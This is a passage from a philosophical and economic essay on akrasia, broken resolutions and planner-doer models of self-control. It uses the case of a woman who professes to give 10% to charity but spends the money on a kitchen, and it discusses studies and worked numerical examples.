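Sam is fictional, so his case can't show how common such choices are. In *Decisions Against Preferences*, Messerli and Reuter asked 115 people about imaginary choices. Some imagined that they had promised to help either an acquaintance or a colleague move furniture, and that friends then invited them to spend a sunny day at a lake. They rated the value of each option, all things considered, and then said which they would choose. In both versions, about 31% of those who chose the furniture had rated the lake higher. Their answers differed significantly from those of a control group that chose between a beach holiday and a city trip, with no promise to keep. People may have rated the lake without counting the broken promise, so Messerli and Reuter told 98 new participants to include every good and bad aspect of an option in its rating. The figures were then 37% for the acquaintance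 and 26% for the colleague.

Messerli and Reuter conclude that people can decide against their preferences without being weak or unreasonable, because a commitment can move them directly. But participants only said whether they would move furniture, and saying that one would keep a promise is flattering, so their rating of the lake may have been the more candid answer. The choice in these studies also favoured duty, whereas the woman's does not. The studies give some reason to doubt that choices always match people's own rankings, but they are weak evidence that people give in to temptation against their better judgement.

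### Akrasia and broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is a failure to stick to an intention, and that philosophers had been discussing something else. He was particularly interested in resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to feel later. Someone who resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, because she knows she will feel lazy, is weak-willed if she stays at home out of laziness, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg. So weakness of will, for Holton, means revising a resolution too readily, and deciding what counts as "too readily" requires judging what it was reasonable to do.

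Akrasia requires a conflict with what a person thinks best at the time she acts, whereas Holton's weakness of will requires a conflict with something she resolved earlier. The woman could suffer from either, both or neither:

| What happens | Akrasia | Weakness of will (Holton) |
|---|---|---|
| She resolves in January to give $500 a month. In March she drops the resolution and orders the kitchen, still thinking that giving is best. | Yes | Yes |
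| She thinks that giving is best but never resolves to do it. She orders the kitchen. | Yes | No |
| She resolves to give, but the brochure persuades her that the kitchen is better after all. | No | Yes |
| She resolves to give, then learns that her mother needs a carer, and reasonably decides to pay for one instead. | No | No |

If she never judged that giving was best or resolved to give, but only said so to impress people, she also suffers from neither.

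The woman in the third row never acts against her judgement at the time, so if her old opinion returns every January, she can fail every year without ever being akratic. Alison McIntyre thinks this is usually worse than knowingly acting against one's judgement. If akrasia alone were irrational, people could avoid irrationality by convincing themselves that they should do whatever they were about to do. McIntyre counts it as a small achievement to give in to temptation and still see clearly what one had reason to do. By this standard, a woman who buys the kitchen and admits that she ought to have given the money away deserves some credit.

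Holton later became less sure that he had captured the ordinary idea. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments and suggested that people apply the term based on several factors rather than a single definition. They add that akrasia and over-ready revision typically occur together. But akrasia doesn't require a weak will. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, discusses people who are strong-willed in acting against their best judgement. The woman would be one of them if she resolved to save for the kitchen, came to think the money should go to charity, and still refused every appeal until she had paid the builder.

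### Why the losing value might be hers

Even if the woman is akratic, it doesn't follow that her true preference is to give. She wanted both to give and to have the kitchen, and she acted on her desire for the kitchen. Someone still has to explain why the desire to give should be the one that counts as hers.

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt explains this kind of conflict by the person's attitude to the two desires. He thought that when an unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain, he makes that desire more truly his own and withdraws from the craving. The strength of the craving then shows only how hard it is to resist. If the woman wants her concern for the poor to determine what she does with the money, Frankfurt would identify her with that concern even in a year when she doesn't act on it.

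Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. A person could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as Frankfurt's wanton is to his first-order ones, and adding a third level wouldn't help. Watson proposed distinguishing valuing from merely wanting. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath but see no value in doing so, not even a value outweighed by other considerations. On this view, people's values are what they would appeal to in a cool moment to defend a judgement about how to live, and a desire can move them even if it isn't based on any of those values.

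The kitchen is a less clear case than the bath. The woman probably does value having a good place to cook, so she can't disown her desire for it as the mother disowns her urge. She can say only that the desire has influenced her more than she thinks the kitchen's value justifies. Watson later accepted that people sometimes wholeheartedly pursue something they don't judge to be best. If so, judging that a gift is best is not quite the same as endorsing it, because endorsement also requires wanting to be moved by that judgement.

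### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt and Watson both side with the reflective part of a person, and Nomy Arpaly shows why this can be a mistake. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and sets off to turn Jim in. But when two men ask about his companion, Huck lies to protect him. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

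Jonathan Bennett brought the case into philosophy in 1974. Huck is akratic, because he acts against his own judgement of what he ought to do, and almost every modern reader thinks he acted better than he believed. Arpaly argued in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck is reluctant to betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person like himself during their journey. On her account, he didn't act well by luck, even though he couldn't put his reason into words. Huck's action shows what he cares about better than the principle he professes, which he picked up from the slave-owning society around him.

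Arpaly's other example is less about morality. Emily has always thought that she should get a PhD in chemistry, and whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness. But she has no great talent for chemistry and is very different from the students who thrive around her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her best judgement but in line with most of what she believes and wants. Arpaly concludes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief". Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still faulty, since she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do. Both sides can be right, because a person can reason badly and still do what suits her best.

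So the woman's reluctance to give could be wiser than her professed value. Perhaps she took the figure of 10% from a church she has since left, and holds money back because she half-notices that her mother is becoming frail. An observer would need to find out what makes her reluctant. Huck lied for Jim's sake, so if the woman's spending rises whenever a new catalogue arrives and doesn't change with her mother's health, the comparison with Huck does little to justify her reluctance.

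### Signs of a weak will

If the woman's will is weak, she should make some effort to give more even when nobody is watching, perhaps by keeping a tally of her gifts or throwing away the catalogues unopened. A hypocrite, who only wants to look generous, would have no reason to do this. Batson's cases of overpowered integrity, in which people stopped acting fairly when threatened with electric shocks, fall between these types.

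Remorse without an audience is another sign that she holds the value, though a less reliable one. Feeling guilty alone in December suggests that she isn't putting on a show for other people, but the guilt may also help her keep thinking of herself as a good person. It is more convincing if she does something to make up for her failure. Remorse also shows only that she sincerely holds the value, not that the value is good, since Huck felt it with nobody to impress when he failed to betray his friend.

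The most telling sign would be her willingness to put money at risk to make herself give. Suppose she asked her bank to send $500 to charity every payday and agreed to a $200 penalty for cancelling. This would make sense if she wants to give and expects to be tempted, but very little sense if her true preference is to keep the $5,400. Experiments on commitment devices rely on this reasoning. Her failure to seek such an arrangement would be weaker evidence the other way, since she may honestly believe every January that she won't need it this year.

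Where her intention came from also matters. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that people are more likely to carry out intentions based on their own beliefs about the results than ones based on social pressure. They are also more likely to follow through if they feel morally obliged to act or expect to regret not acting. But they are less likely to carry out an intention that serves their identity once other people notice it, apparently because they already feel like the person they meant to become. Telling her friends about the 10% may therefore give the woman part of what she wanted from it, even if she was sincere.

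### How far intentions change behaviour

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, so differences in intention account for about 18% of the variation in what people do. The correlation falls to 0.22 in studies that take past behaviour into account. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies with 47,548 participants. The gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". Sheeran has estimated that about 47% of people who intend to do something fail to do it, a figure cited in *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong.

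A correlation can't show that intentions cause behaviour, because people may be predicting what they would have done anyway. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which a randomly chosen group received a treatment that strengthened their intentions, and checked whether their behaviour changed too. Conner and Norman describe two later reviews of the same kind, one by Ryan Rhodes and Lisa Dickau (2012) on physical activity and one by McDermott and colleagues (2016) on physical activity and healthy eating. All three reviews measure effects by *d*, the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups, in standard deviations.

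| Review | Experiments | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group (*d* = 0.66) and did more of the behaviour than about 64% of them (*d* = 0.36). Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 in Webb and Sheeran's data. But 15 further experiments barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) and still changed behaviour (*d* = 0.20), so the treatments probably worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident.

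Researchers who strengthen an intention usually get some of the matching behaviour, and this counts against the extreme view that professed intentions are only talk. These results don't show that the people who failed to act were weak-willed, since some simply forgot. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. The behaviours in these reviews mostly benefit the person who performs them, so the figures for charity may be different.

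The research supports Holton's emphasis on revision. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. Sheeran and Webb add that when people want one thing and think they should do another, they often come up with reasons to indulge themselves. Many failures may therefore resemble the third row of the table above, in which the woman talks herself into buying the kitchen before she does so.

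### Failing without being troubled

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that it applies to her, because she may never have been aiming at 10%. She fails every year by about the same amount and seems comfortable about it, whereas people who are really trying to hit a target usually miss by varying amounts and mind when they do.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed this suspicion into a general theory. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2018), he proposes that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. As evidence, he cites an experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors had been stealing the fossilized wood. When a sign asked visitors not to take wood, 1.7% took some, compared with 8% when a sign said that many past visitors had taken it.

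Schwitzgebel also draws on his research with Joshua Rust into whether professional ethicists behave better than other professors. They used nineteen main measures, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails, returning library books and calling one's mother. Ethicists held stricter views than other professors on several issues, including charity, but mostly behaved no differently. In a survey of American professors, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, almost the same as the 38% for all respondents. Schwitzgebel imagines an ethicist called Max who convinces himself in class that eating meat is wrong and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. If Max aims to be about as good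 as the people around him, he will think less of everyone, himself included, but have no reason to stop eating meat.

The survey is weaker evidence of individual inconsistency than it looks, because the 40% of ethicists who did not rate eating meat as bad could account for all of the 37% who ate it. But ethicists condemned meat far more often than everyone else and ate about as much of it, which still needs explaining. Moral mediocrity would explain this, but so would weakness of will, if people with strict judgements give in to habit and the cafeteria menu as easily as people with lax ones. Schwitzgebel also mentions other explanations, such as that people who go into ethics need arguments to behave as well as others do without them. He offers his theory as a conjecture, and notes that 92% of the park's visitors left the wood alone even after reading the worst sign.

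Another difficulty for the theory is that most people think they are morally better than average. If they were aiming for the middle and thought they were above it, they could relax. Schwitzgebel replies that "aiming" refers to how people adjust their behaviour, whatever they believe about themselves. But most people will end up near the average whatever they are trying to do, so the evidence that they aim for it has to come from how they adjust, not from their being average.

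He has a good test for this. A student says she is aiming for a B+ and gets a C+. If she works harder afterwards, she probably meant it. If she is disappointed but changes nothing, she was only hoping to get a B+ without the extra work. The woman finds out that she has fallen short when she adds up her donations in December. If she then raises her monthly gift to $200 and lets it slip back by June, she has failed again, but she was trying to give more. If she sighs and leaves it at $50 every year, the sceptic is probably right that she isn't aiming at 10%.

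That still wouldn't make her a hypocrite. She may sincerely believe that giving 10% is morally best, as Max believes about vegetarianism, and still be content to do what her neighbours do. She wouldn't be akratic when she bought the kitchen, because she would have judged only what is morally best, not what is best for her to do all things considered. Nor would she endorse the value in Frankfurt's sense, since she could honestly say no if the assistant asked whether she wished her concern for the poor had decided the matter.

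## Third reading: a planner and a doer in one person

She might instead say yes in January and no on the day the bill for the kitchen arrives, and be honest both times. On the dual-self reading, her answer depends on which of her two sets of preferences is stronger when the assistant asks. Plato compared the soul to a chariot pulled by a well-behaved horse and an unruly one, and Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator inside each person who judges that person's passions. Shefrin and Thaler turned this old idea into an economic model in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), an early version of their 1981 paper.

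Shefrin and Thaler started from a puzzle about saving. In standard economic theory, a person can't benefit from removing some of her own options. Yet many Americans saved in Christmas clubs, which for many years paid no interest, when an ordinary savings account would have paid some. The clubs helped people avoid spending the money. Self-control seems to require both a controller and someone to control, so they modeled each person as both.

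### One planner and many doers

The model divides a life into periods. A separate doer controls spending in each period, so a life of sixty years contains sixty doers, and a single planner lasts throughout. This year's doer gets satisfaction *Z*₁ from this year's spending and cares about nothing else. The planner spends nothing itself, and its utility is

*V*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, *Z*₃, …)

which means that it depends on how satisfied every doer is, from this year's to the last.

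All the doers draw on the same lifetime income. Without the planner, the first doer would borrow against everything the woman will ever earn, spend it this year and leave the others nothing. Hardly anyone behaves like that, so the planner must have some control over the doers, and the model gives it two tools.

The first is to change the doer's incentives. The planner can make him feel guilty, so that he enjoys each extra dollar he spends less and stops sooner. But Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt can't curb his spending without also reducing his pleasure. If the woman thinks about famine while she looks at kitchens, she may choose a cheaper one, but she will also like it less. The planner therefore adds guilt only until a little more would take as much pleasure from this year's doer as it would give the later ones, who inherit more money and need less guilt.

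The second is to restrict the doer's options. The planner could put the woman's savings into an annuity that pays each doer a fixed amount, or forbid borrowing. A strict rule spares the doer the guilt, because he can enjoy whatever he is still able to spend. But strict rules usually need someone outside to enforce them, and they work badly when there are good reasons for an exception. Most people therefore also use rules of thumb, such as never borrowing or always saving a fixed share of their pay. The best ones are simple and have almost no exceptions, because a doer who has to decide whether a rule applies to him will tend to decide that it doesn't. By this standard, "give 10%" is a better rule than "give generously when you can afford it".

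Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. When the owner made the loan decisions himself, he did better by interviewing applicants as well as using a scoring formula. The officer judges people just as well, but he doesn't keep the profits and may get careless, so the owner may do better to rely on the formula alone. The owner could also pay the officer out of profits or check a sample of his decisions. People use similar methods on themselves. Some academics agree to speak at a conference to make themselves write the paper. Some college basketball players with professional contracts have asked for a $10,000 bonus for graduating because the ordinary rewards of a degree seemed too far off.

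Shefrin and Thaler consider this resemblance strong support for their model. It does show that people try to manage their own future behaviour. But someone with one self and a weak will could use all of these methods too, so the resemblance doesn't favour two selves over one.

### Two selves who differ only in patience

In this model, the planner could have almost any view about how the doers should fare. In Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), by contrast, the long-run self values what happens in each period exactly as that period's short-run self does. If a good dinner is worth 10 to the short-run self who eats it, it is worth 10 to the long-run self. The two differ only because the short-run self ignores all later periods and the long-run self counts them.

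Each period has two steps. The long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants but makes the period less pleasant for both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best. Since the long-run self can predict the result of each amount of control, the contest works out the same as one person maximizing her lifetime utility with an extra cost to pay. In the simplest version, that cost is

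*γ* × (present pleasure of the most tempting option − present pleasure of the option chosen)

The number *γ* (gamma) measures how hard she finds it to resist. If it is zero, she behaves like a perfectly patient planner.

In this model, the long-run self has to exert self-control again each day, however firmly it behaved the day before. But limiting what later short-run selves have access to takes almost no effort, because today's short-run self doesn't care what happens tomorrow. Fudenberg and Levine picture a person who visits her bank in the afternoon and a nightclub in the evening. There is nothing to buy at the bank, so she calmly withdraws the amount she wants to spend. At the club she spends all of it, with no need for self-control. If someone unexpectedly hands her a little more cash there, she spends that too, but she would save part of a large windfall.

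The same idea may explain why many people will give something to a homeless person but few will empty their pockets. The difference between a dollar and a pocketful is trivial compared with lifetime wealth, so it is odd that people choose so carefully between them. Their care makes much more sense if they are comparing the gift with the cash they have for the evening.

### The 10% gift in numbers

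Suppose that one month's gift of $500 lowers the woman's satisfaction by 10 units on the day she makes it and raises it by 14 units later, perhaps when she reads about the clinic it helped fund. Economists usually represent present bias by multiplying every gain or loss after today by a fraction, *β* (beta), which is 0.6 in this example.

In January, she thinks about giving in March. The cost and the reward are both in the future, so both shrink by the same proportion:

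0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4

The result is positive, and she plans to give. When March comes, the cost is immediate and only the reward shrinks:

0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6

Now she would rather keep the money, though she has learned nothing new about the charity or the kitchen. If she thinks about April, the calculation gives 2.4 again, so she sincerely intends to start next month.

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-run self gains 14 − 10 = 4 if she gives. Keeping the money would be 10 units more pleasant today, so resisting the temptation reduces her payoff by 10*γ*. She gives only if 10*γ* is less than 4, so *γ* must be below 0.4.

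| *γ* | Cost of resisting | Gain left over | Does she give? | Value to her of a binding standing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −1 | No | 4 |
| 0.67 | 6.7 | −2.7 | No | 4 |

The last column compares what she gets by using willpower with the full 4 units she would get if the bank sent the money before she could spend it. A binding order is worth something to her even when she would have given anyway, because it saves her the struggle. The assistant's donation would be worth somewhat less, because she would have to resist cancelling it.

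A present bias of 0.6 leads to the same decision on the day as a *γ* of about 0.67, and in general *β* matches 1/(1 + *γ*). Fudenberg and Levine point out that the two models can produce identical preferences for an unexpected choice in the nightclub. But with present bias alone, the woman is a new person every month, patient about all the later months and impatient about her own, whereas in the dual-self model one patient self persists throughout and repeatedly fails to get its way.

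Neither calculation explains the $50 a month she gives. Call each $50 one unit. Each unit she gives gains her 0.4 and costs her *γ*, so she should give either all ten or none. But Fudenberg and Levine, in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, argue that self-control gets harder the more of it a person uses, partly because people resist temptation less well when they have something else on their minds. Suppose the cost is 0.2 times the square of the units she gives. One unit then gains 0.4 and costs 0.2, two units gain 0.8 and cost 0.8, and ten gain 4 and cost 20. She does best to give one unit, or $50 a month. This matches what she gives, but only because of the choice of 0.2, and the image model could also produce the same gift.

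A present bias of 0.6 is also stronger than some experiments suggest. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela estimated values between 0.902 and 0.924 for choices about money, and found a bias only when people received same-day payments immediately after the experiment. At 0.9, the woman would give in March, since 0.9 × 14 − 10 = 2.6. She would break her plan only if the later reward were worth between 10 and about 11, which would make the gift barely worthwhile. People don't consume cash when they receive it, so experiments with cash may underestimate how tempting a new kitchen is. Still, impatience would have to be quite strong to stop her from making a gift she thinks is clearly worthwhile.

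### When the reward of giving arrives

These calculations also depend on when the reward arrives. Suppose the 14 units come as a warm feeling at the moment she presses the button. Giving is then worth 14 − 10 = 4 on the day, and she gives as planned. If the warm feeling is worth only 8, giving is worth −2 on the day and 0.6 × (8 − 10) = −1.2 in January, so she never plans to give. Present bias can't make her change her mind, because it discounts both the cost and the reward in January and neither on the day. Impatience by itself explains a gap between planned and actual giving only if the reward comes later than the cost.

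Retirement saving clearly meets this condition, because a worker gives up spending today for an income decades later. Charity often may not, because the relevant benefit is the donor's own. The clinic opens months after the woman donates, but many donors probably get something out of giving at once, and even a fully short-sighted doer would give if it felt good.

The timing of gifts can also matter for reasons that have little to do with self-control. In *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) asked people to give $5 to charity. About 30% agreed when they had to pay that day, and giving rose by half when they would pay a week later. They argue that existing models of self-control can't explain this increase, even though it resembles a generous planner committing a stingy doer. They attribute it to the warm glow of giving and to people's concern for their image.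 Someone who says yes now and pays next week can feel or look generous twice for a single gift. So a person may prefer to give later without having two selves, and her preference may be partly about her image.

### A planner who is more generous than the doer

The woman's story doesn't sound much like impatience anyway. She seems to care more about the poor when she makes plans than when she spends money. Neither basic model implies this, so a planner with more altruistic tastes is an extra assumption. When Shefrin and Thaler call doers "selfish", they mean that each doer ignores the same person's other doers, not that he ignores other people, and they add that doers needn't be completely selfish even in this sense. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a short-run self who valued the stranger's welfare today would value it exactly as much as the long-run self does.

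In *Animal Spirits*, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue distinguish a deliberative system, which assesses options against a person's broad goals, from an affective system of emotions and drives. It takes effort for the deliberative system to move behaviour away from what the affective system would produce on its own. If principles such as fairness mainly influence the first system, and hunger, comfort and fear mainly the second, people will often approve of more generosity than they feel.

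This can produce a gap even without a delay. Suppose the woman's deliberative system values the gift at 14, her affective system values it at 3, and both value the money at 10. Giving means forgoing 7 units of felt pleasure, so she gives only if 4 is more than 7*γ*, or *γ* is below about 0.57. If a photograph of a sick child raises the felt value of the gift from 3 to 9, she forgoes only 1 unit and will give unless *γ* is above 4. If it raises the felt value to 12, she needs no self-control to give. *Altruism and Self Control* (Dreber, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2014) also connects dual-self theory with altruism.

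Some evidence supports the assumption that selfishness is a temptation. Burks and colleagues (2009) found that less present-biased people cooperated more in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the second player can profit by betraying the first. But patient people may also differ in other ways, such as their upbringing. Duffy and Smith (2012) gave players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma an extra mental task to weaken their self-control, but the outcomes did not change. Experiments that hurry people's decisions test the same idea more directly, and they have also had mixed results.

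Other research suggests that the roles may be reversed. *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* adapts Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's framework to helping behaviour, with caring coming from feeling. In this account, sympathy is immature and irrational, and responds to whoever is close, similar or vividly described. Deliberation is rational but uncaring, so a reader can work out that a lovable character in a children's book needs no help and that many living people do, without wanting to help them.

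*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) tested something similar in field experiments. People tend to give more to one identifiable victim than to a large group known only as a statistic. People who were taught about this inconsistency, or encouraged to notice it, gave less to the identifiable victim and no more to the group, so total giving fell. If deliberation always strengthened a generous planner, giving to the group should have risen.

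Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, question whether generosity needs two systems. They show that a single computational model of choice can reproduce patterns in behaviour and brain activity that other researchers attributed to self-control. In their model, people sometimes choose the generous option by mistake.

An altruistic planner therefore seems a reasonable description of some people, but not of everyone. The woman may well be one of those people, because she professes concern for a large and distant group and seems to feel little when it is time to pay. But then the model describes her gap without explaining why her planner cares more about strangers than her doer does.

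### How a planner could learn about the doer

A planner also has to know how strong the doer's temptations are. In *Learning Self-Control* (2011), the economist S. Nageeb Ali models a planner who is unsure about this. Each time she leaves herself free to choose, she finds out whether she gives in, and she uses the result to decide how much to restrict her choices next time.

Suppose that on 1 January the woman thinks there is an 80% chance that she is the kind of person who makes the gift in nine months out of ten, and a 20% chance that she is the kind who makes it in only one. If she misses January, Bayes' rule cuts her confidence that she is the first kind to 31%, because (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31. If she misses February as well, it falls to about 5%, so by March she should be asking for a standing order.

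She has instead been making the same plan for years, so either she isn't learning or she isn't really planning. She may fail to learn because she treats each failure as an exception, blaming the kitchen this year and the roof last year. Bénabou and Tirole have also suggested that people remember their past actions better than the feelings behind them, and so misjudge how tempted they will be. In Ali's model, learning can also stop too early. If she binds herself completely, she never finds out whether she still needs to, and she may keep a restriction she no longer needs.

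### Ainslie's objection

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied self-control since the 1970s, thinks the planner doesn't exist. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) argues that a person contains only a succession of motives, each seeking the most reward as judged from its own point in time. Bargaining among these motives produces what looks like a planner.

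In the example, a single gift on the day comes to −1.6, and a gift next month comes to 2.4. If the woman could choose both at once, the total would be 0.8, and she would give. Ainslie calls this effect bundling. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found it in students who chose five times, several days apart, between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Many more students took the larger, later sums when they had to make all five choices at the start. The same happened with slices of pizza, and rats also became more patient when they chose sugar water for three trials at once.

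But the woman can't usually make next month's choice in advance. She can keep the money now and plan to give from April, which would suit her better than either. Ainslie answers that she treats today's choice as evidence about herself. If she doesn't give in March, she has little reason to expect she will in April, so she stands to lose the whole series of gifts, not just this one. Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students, who were still free to choose each time, that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose in future. This group was more patient than the students who got no such suggestion but less patient than those who chose everything at once.

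Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now, she may as well smoke this one. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, this cigarette is harmless, and she may as well smoke it too. Refusing makes sense only while her future is uncertain and today's choice seems to bear on it. Likewise, if the woman knew that she would give 10% from April onwards, she could keep March's money without worrying.

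This explains why some resolutions are easier to keep than others. A drinker can easily tell some drinking from none, and Ainslie cites studies in which about half of alcoholics managed to stop. Dieters have to eat something, so they can always argue about what counts as a lapse, and about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Ten percent of income is a fairly clear line for a donor, but a new kitchen is a good excuse for giving less one year because it is a rare expense.

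Ainslie objects that dual-self models need a special source of motivation to give the planner its authority, and he finds it unclear why the short-run self in Fudenberg and Levine's model doesn't simply take over. He also argues that the same motive can be the planner in one conflict and the doer in another. A man's wish for revenge is the doer when it threatens his long-term friendships, but the planner when he has to control an urge to panic to carry it out well. The models also imply that resisting a large temptation always takes a lot of effort. Yet Orthodox Jews who smoke on weekdays but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining that day takes little effort, although they presumably still like cigarettes. Effort seems to depend more on how evenly matched the competing motives are than on how much a person gives up.

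The last criticism counts strongly against basing the cost only on pleasure forgone. The second is less damaging, since an economist can use "planner" and "doer" as names for two sides of one conflict without claiming that everyone has exactly two selves. Shefrin and Thaler's list of the planner's techniques even includes one of Ainslie's earlier ideas, the private side bet, in which a dieter treats one doughnut as the loss of the whole diet. Ainslie's account has weaknesses too. He admits that direct evidence for bargaining is hard to get, because so much depends on how people interpret their own choices, and that his theory can't predict a unique choice from a person's past incentives. The theory could therefore fit almost anything the woman does.

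If he is right, though, she has no patient self whom the assistant could consult to find her true preference. Her 10% rule is more like a truce between her motives in different months, and she will keep it in any one month only while she expects to keep it in the others.

### Whether the selves are real

Most of the economists do not claim that a person literally contains two selves. Shefrin and Thaler write that individuals behave "as if they possessed two separate sets of preferences". Fudenberg and Levine call the language of selves suggestive and say that their model applies equally well to a single self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems. They have also adjusted the selves when the mathematics gave odd results. A completely short-sighted self treats a reward now quite differently from the same reward a moment later, so in *Timing and Self-Control* (2012) they let the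 short-run selves care somewhat about the future.

Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, takes the idea more literally. He argues that ordinary economic theory describes only the outcome of a decision and that dual-self models can describe how people reach it. In ordinary theory, someone who makes a bad choice has underestimated the later consequences or given them too little weight. Embrey adds that she may have acted without considering them at all. He thinks this is especially likely when people are drunk, tired, stressed or poor. Such a lapse would explain an impulsive midnight purchase, but not a kitchen someone spends months choosing.

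For a time, brain imaging seemed to show that the planner and the doer were physically separate. Samuel McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) reported that some areas of the limbic system, an evolutionarily older part of the brain, responded only when a reward was about to arrive, while areas of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at every delay. The limbic areas looked like the doer and the prefrontal areas like the planner, and Fudenberg and Levine cite the result as consistent with their model.

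According to Ainslie, work by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) and a later study contradicted the claim that some of the brain's valuation areas ignore delayed rewards. All of these areas responded to delayed rewards and discounted them at the same rate. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that the doer has a brain area of his own.

The dispute did not settle whether people behave as the models predict. A single signal of value could result from two earlier influences, just as a bank can announce one decision about a loan after the owner and the officer have argued over it. If separate brain areas had turned out to favour different rewards, Ainslie could still have replied that they normally work together to produce one choice. In later work, Ainslie adds that imaging studies have mostly equated willpower with suppressing an urge, whereas philosophers usually mean keeping a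 resolution. The woman's problem is more one of keeping a resolution, because hers has to last from January until the money leaves her account.

### Whose preferences count

Even with a perfect picture of two selves in the brain, the assistant wouldn't know which of them to serve. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of a man who, at three in the afternoon, prefers fish for dinner but knows he will want meat at dinner time. He shops at three. He has no reason to buy the fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is somehow the right one, and the time of day doesn't make it right.

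They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. If he could telephone his order at three o'clock, he would order the right amount, and doing so seems sensible. He himself regards his hungry judgement as biased. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz was the first to analyse plans that people later want to abandon, and he trusted their earlier preferences. Shefrin and Thaler observe that this was a value judgement. Their own model assumes that the person shares it.

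So whoever uses the model has to decide whether to side with the planner or the doer. The woman could say that the kitchen showroom distorts her judgement, as the smell of food distorts the diner's. She could equally say that in January, when the money isn't yet at stake, she doesn't properly feel what 10% would cost her. The equations are the same in both cases, as critics of routinely siding with the planner have emphasised.

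The case for the planner is stronger in some versions than in others. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self values each period as the woman herself does when it comes, but also counts the later ones. When it holds back this year's spending for her retirement, an older version of her benefits. The same defence doesn't work for a planner who is more altruistic than the doers. If it gives away $6,000 a year, this year's doer goes without the kitchen, later doers may have less to live on, and the benefit goes mainly to people she will never meet. Their benefit may be an excellent reason to give the money, but it is a moral reason, and it doesn't follow from her being more patient in January than in March.

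## Whether evidence can tell the readings apart

If siding with the planner is a moral judgement, choosing among the three readings may be one too. Scott Alexander made a similar argument in 2009 in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*. The essay describes a cynical theory of the drinker, which is Caplan's view, and a naive theory, which takes the drinker at his word.

Alexander asked which part of the mind is supposed to prefer the whiskey, and doubted that it was the conscious part. He had never caught himself planning to browse the internet while pretending he would rather study. As far as he could tell, he did prefer studying, and he had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anybody. A cynic can accept all this by adding that people believe their own signals, but then the cynic and the naive person are describing the same events. The naive person thinks the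 drinker's unconscious mind has hijacked his actions, and the cynic thinks his conscious mind has hijacked his thoughts. Alexander concluded that they disagree only about which half of the mind deserves sympathy.

A commenter called pjeby went further and denied that there are two sides. The drinker prefers to drink, and he also prefers that nobody think of him that way. Both preferences belong to a single set, and saying one thing while doing another may be the best compromise his brain has found by trial and error. The formula for giving for show, *U* = *v* − *c* + *w* × *R*, already fits this view, because it adds the wish to look good to everything else the woman wants. On this view, she cares about both the poor and her image, to different degrees, so it makes no sense to ask which one she really cares about.

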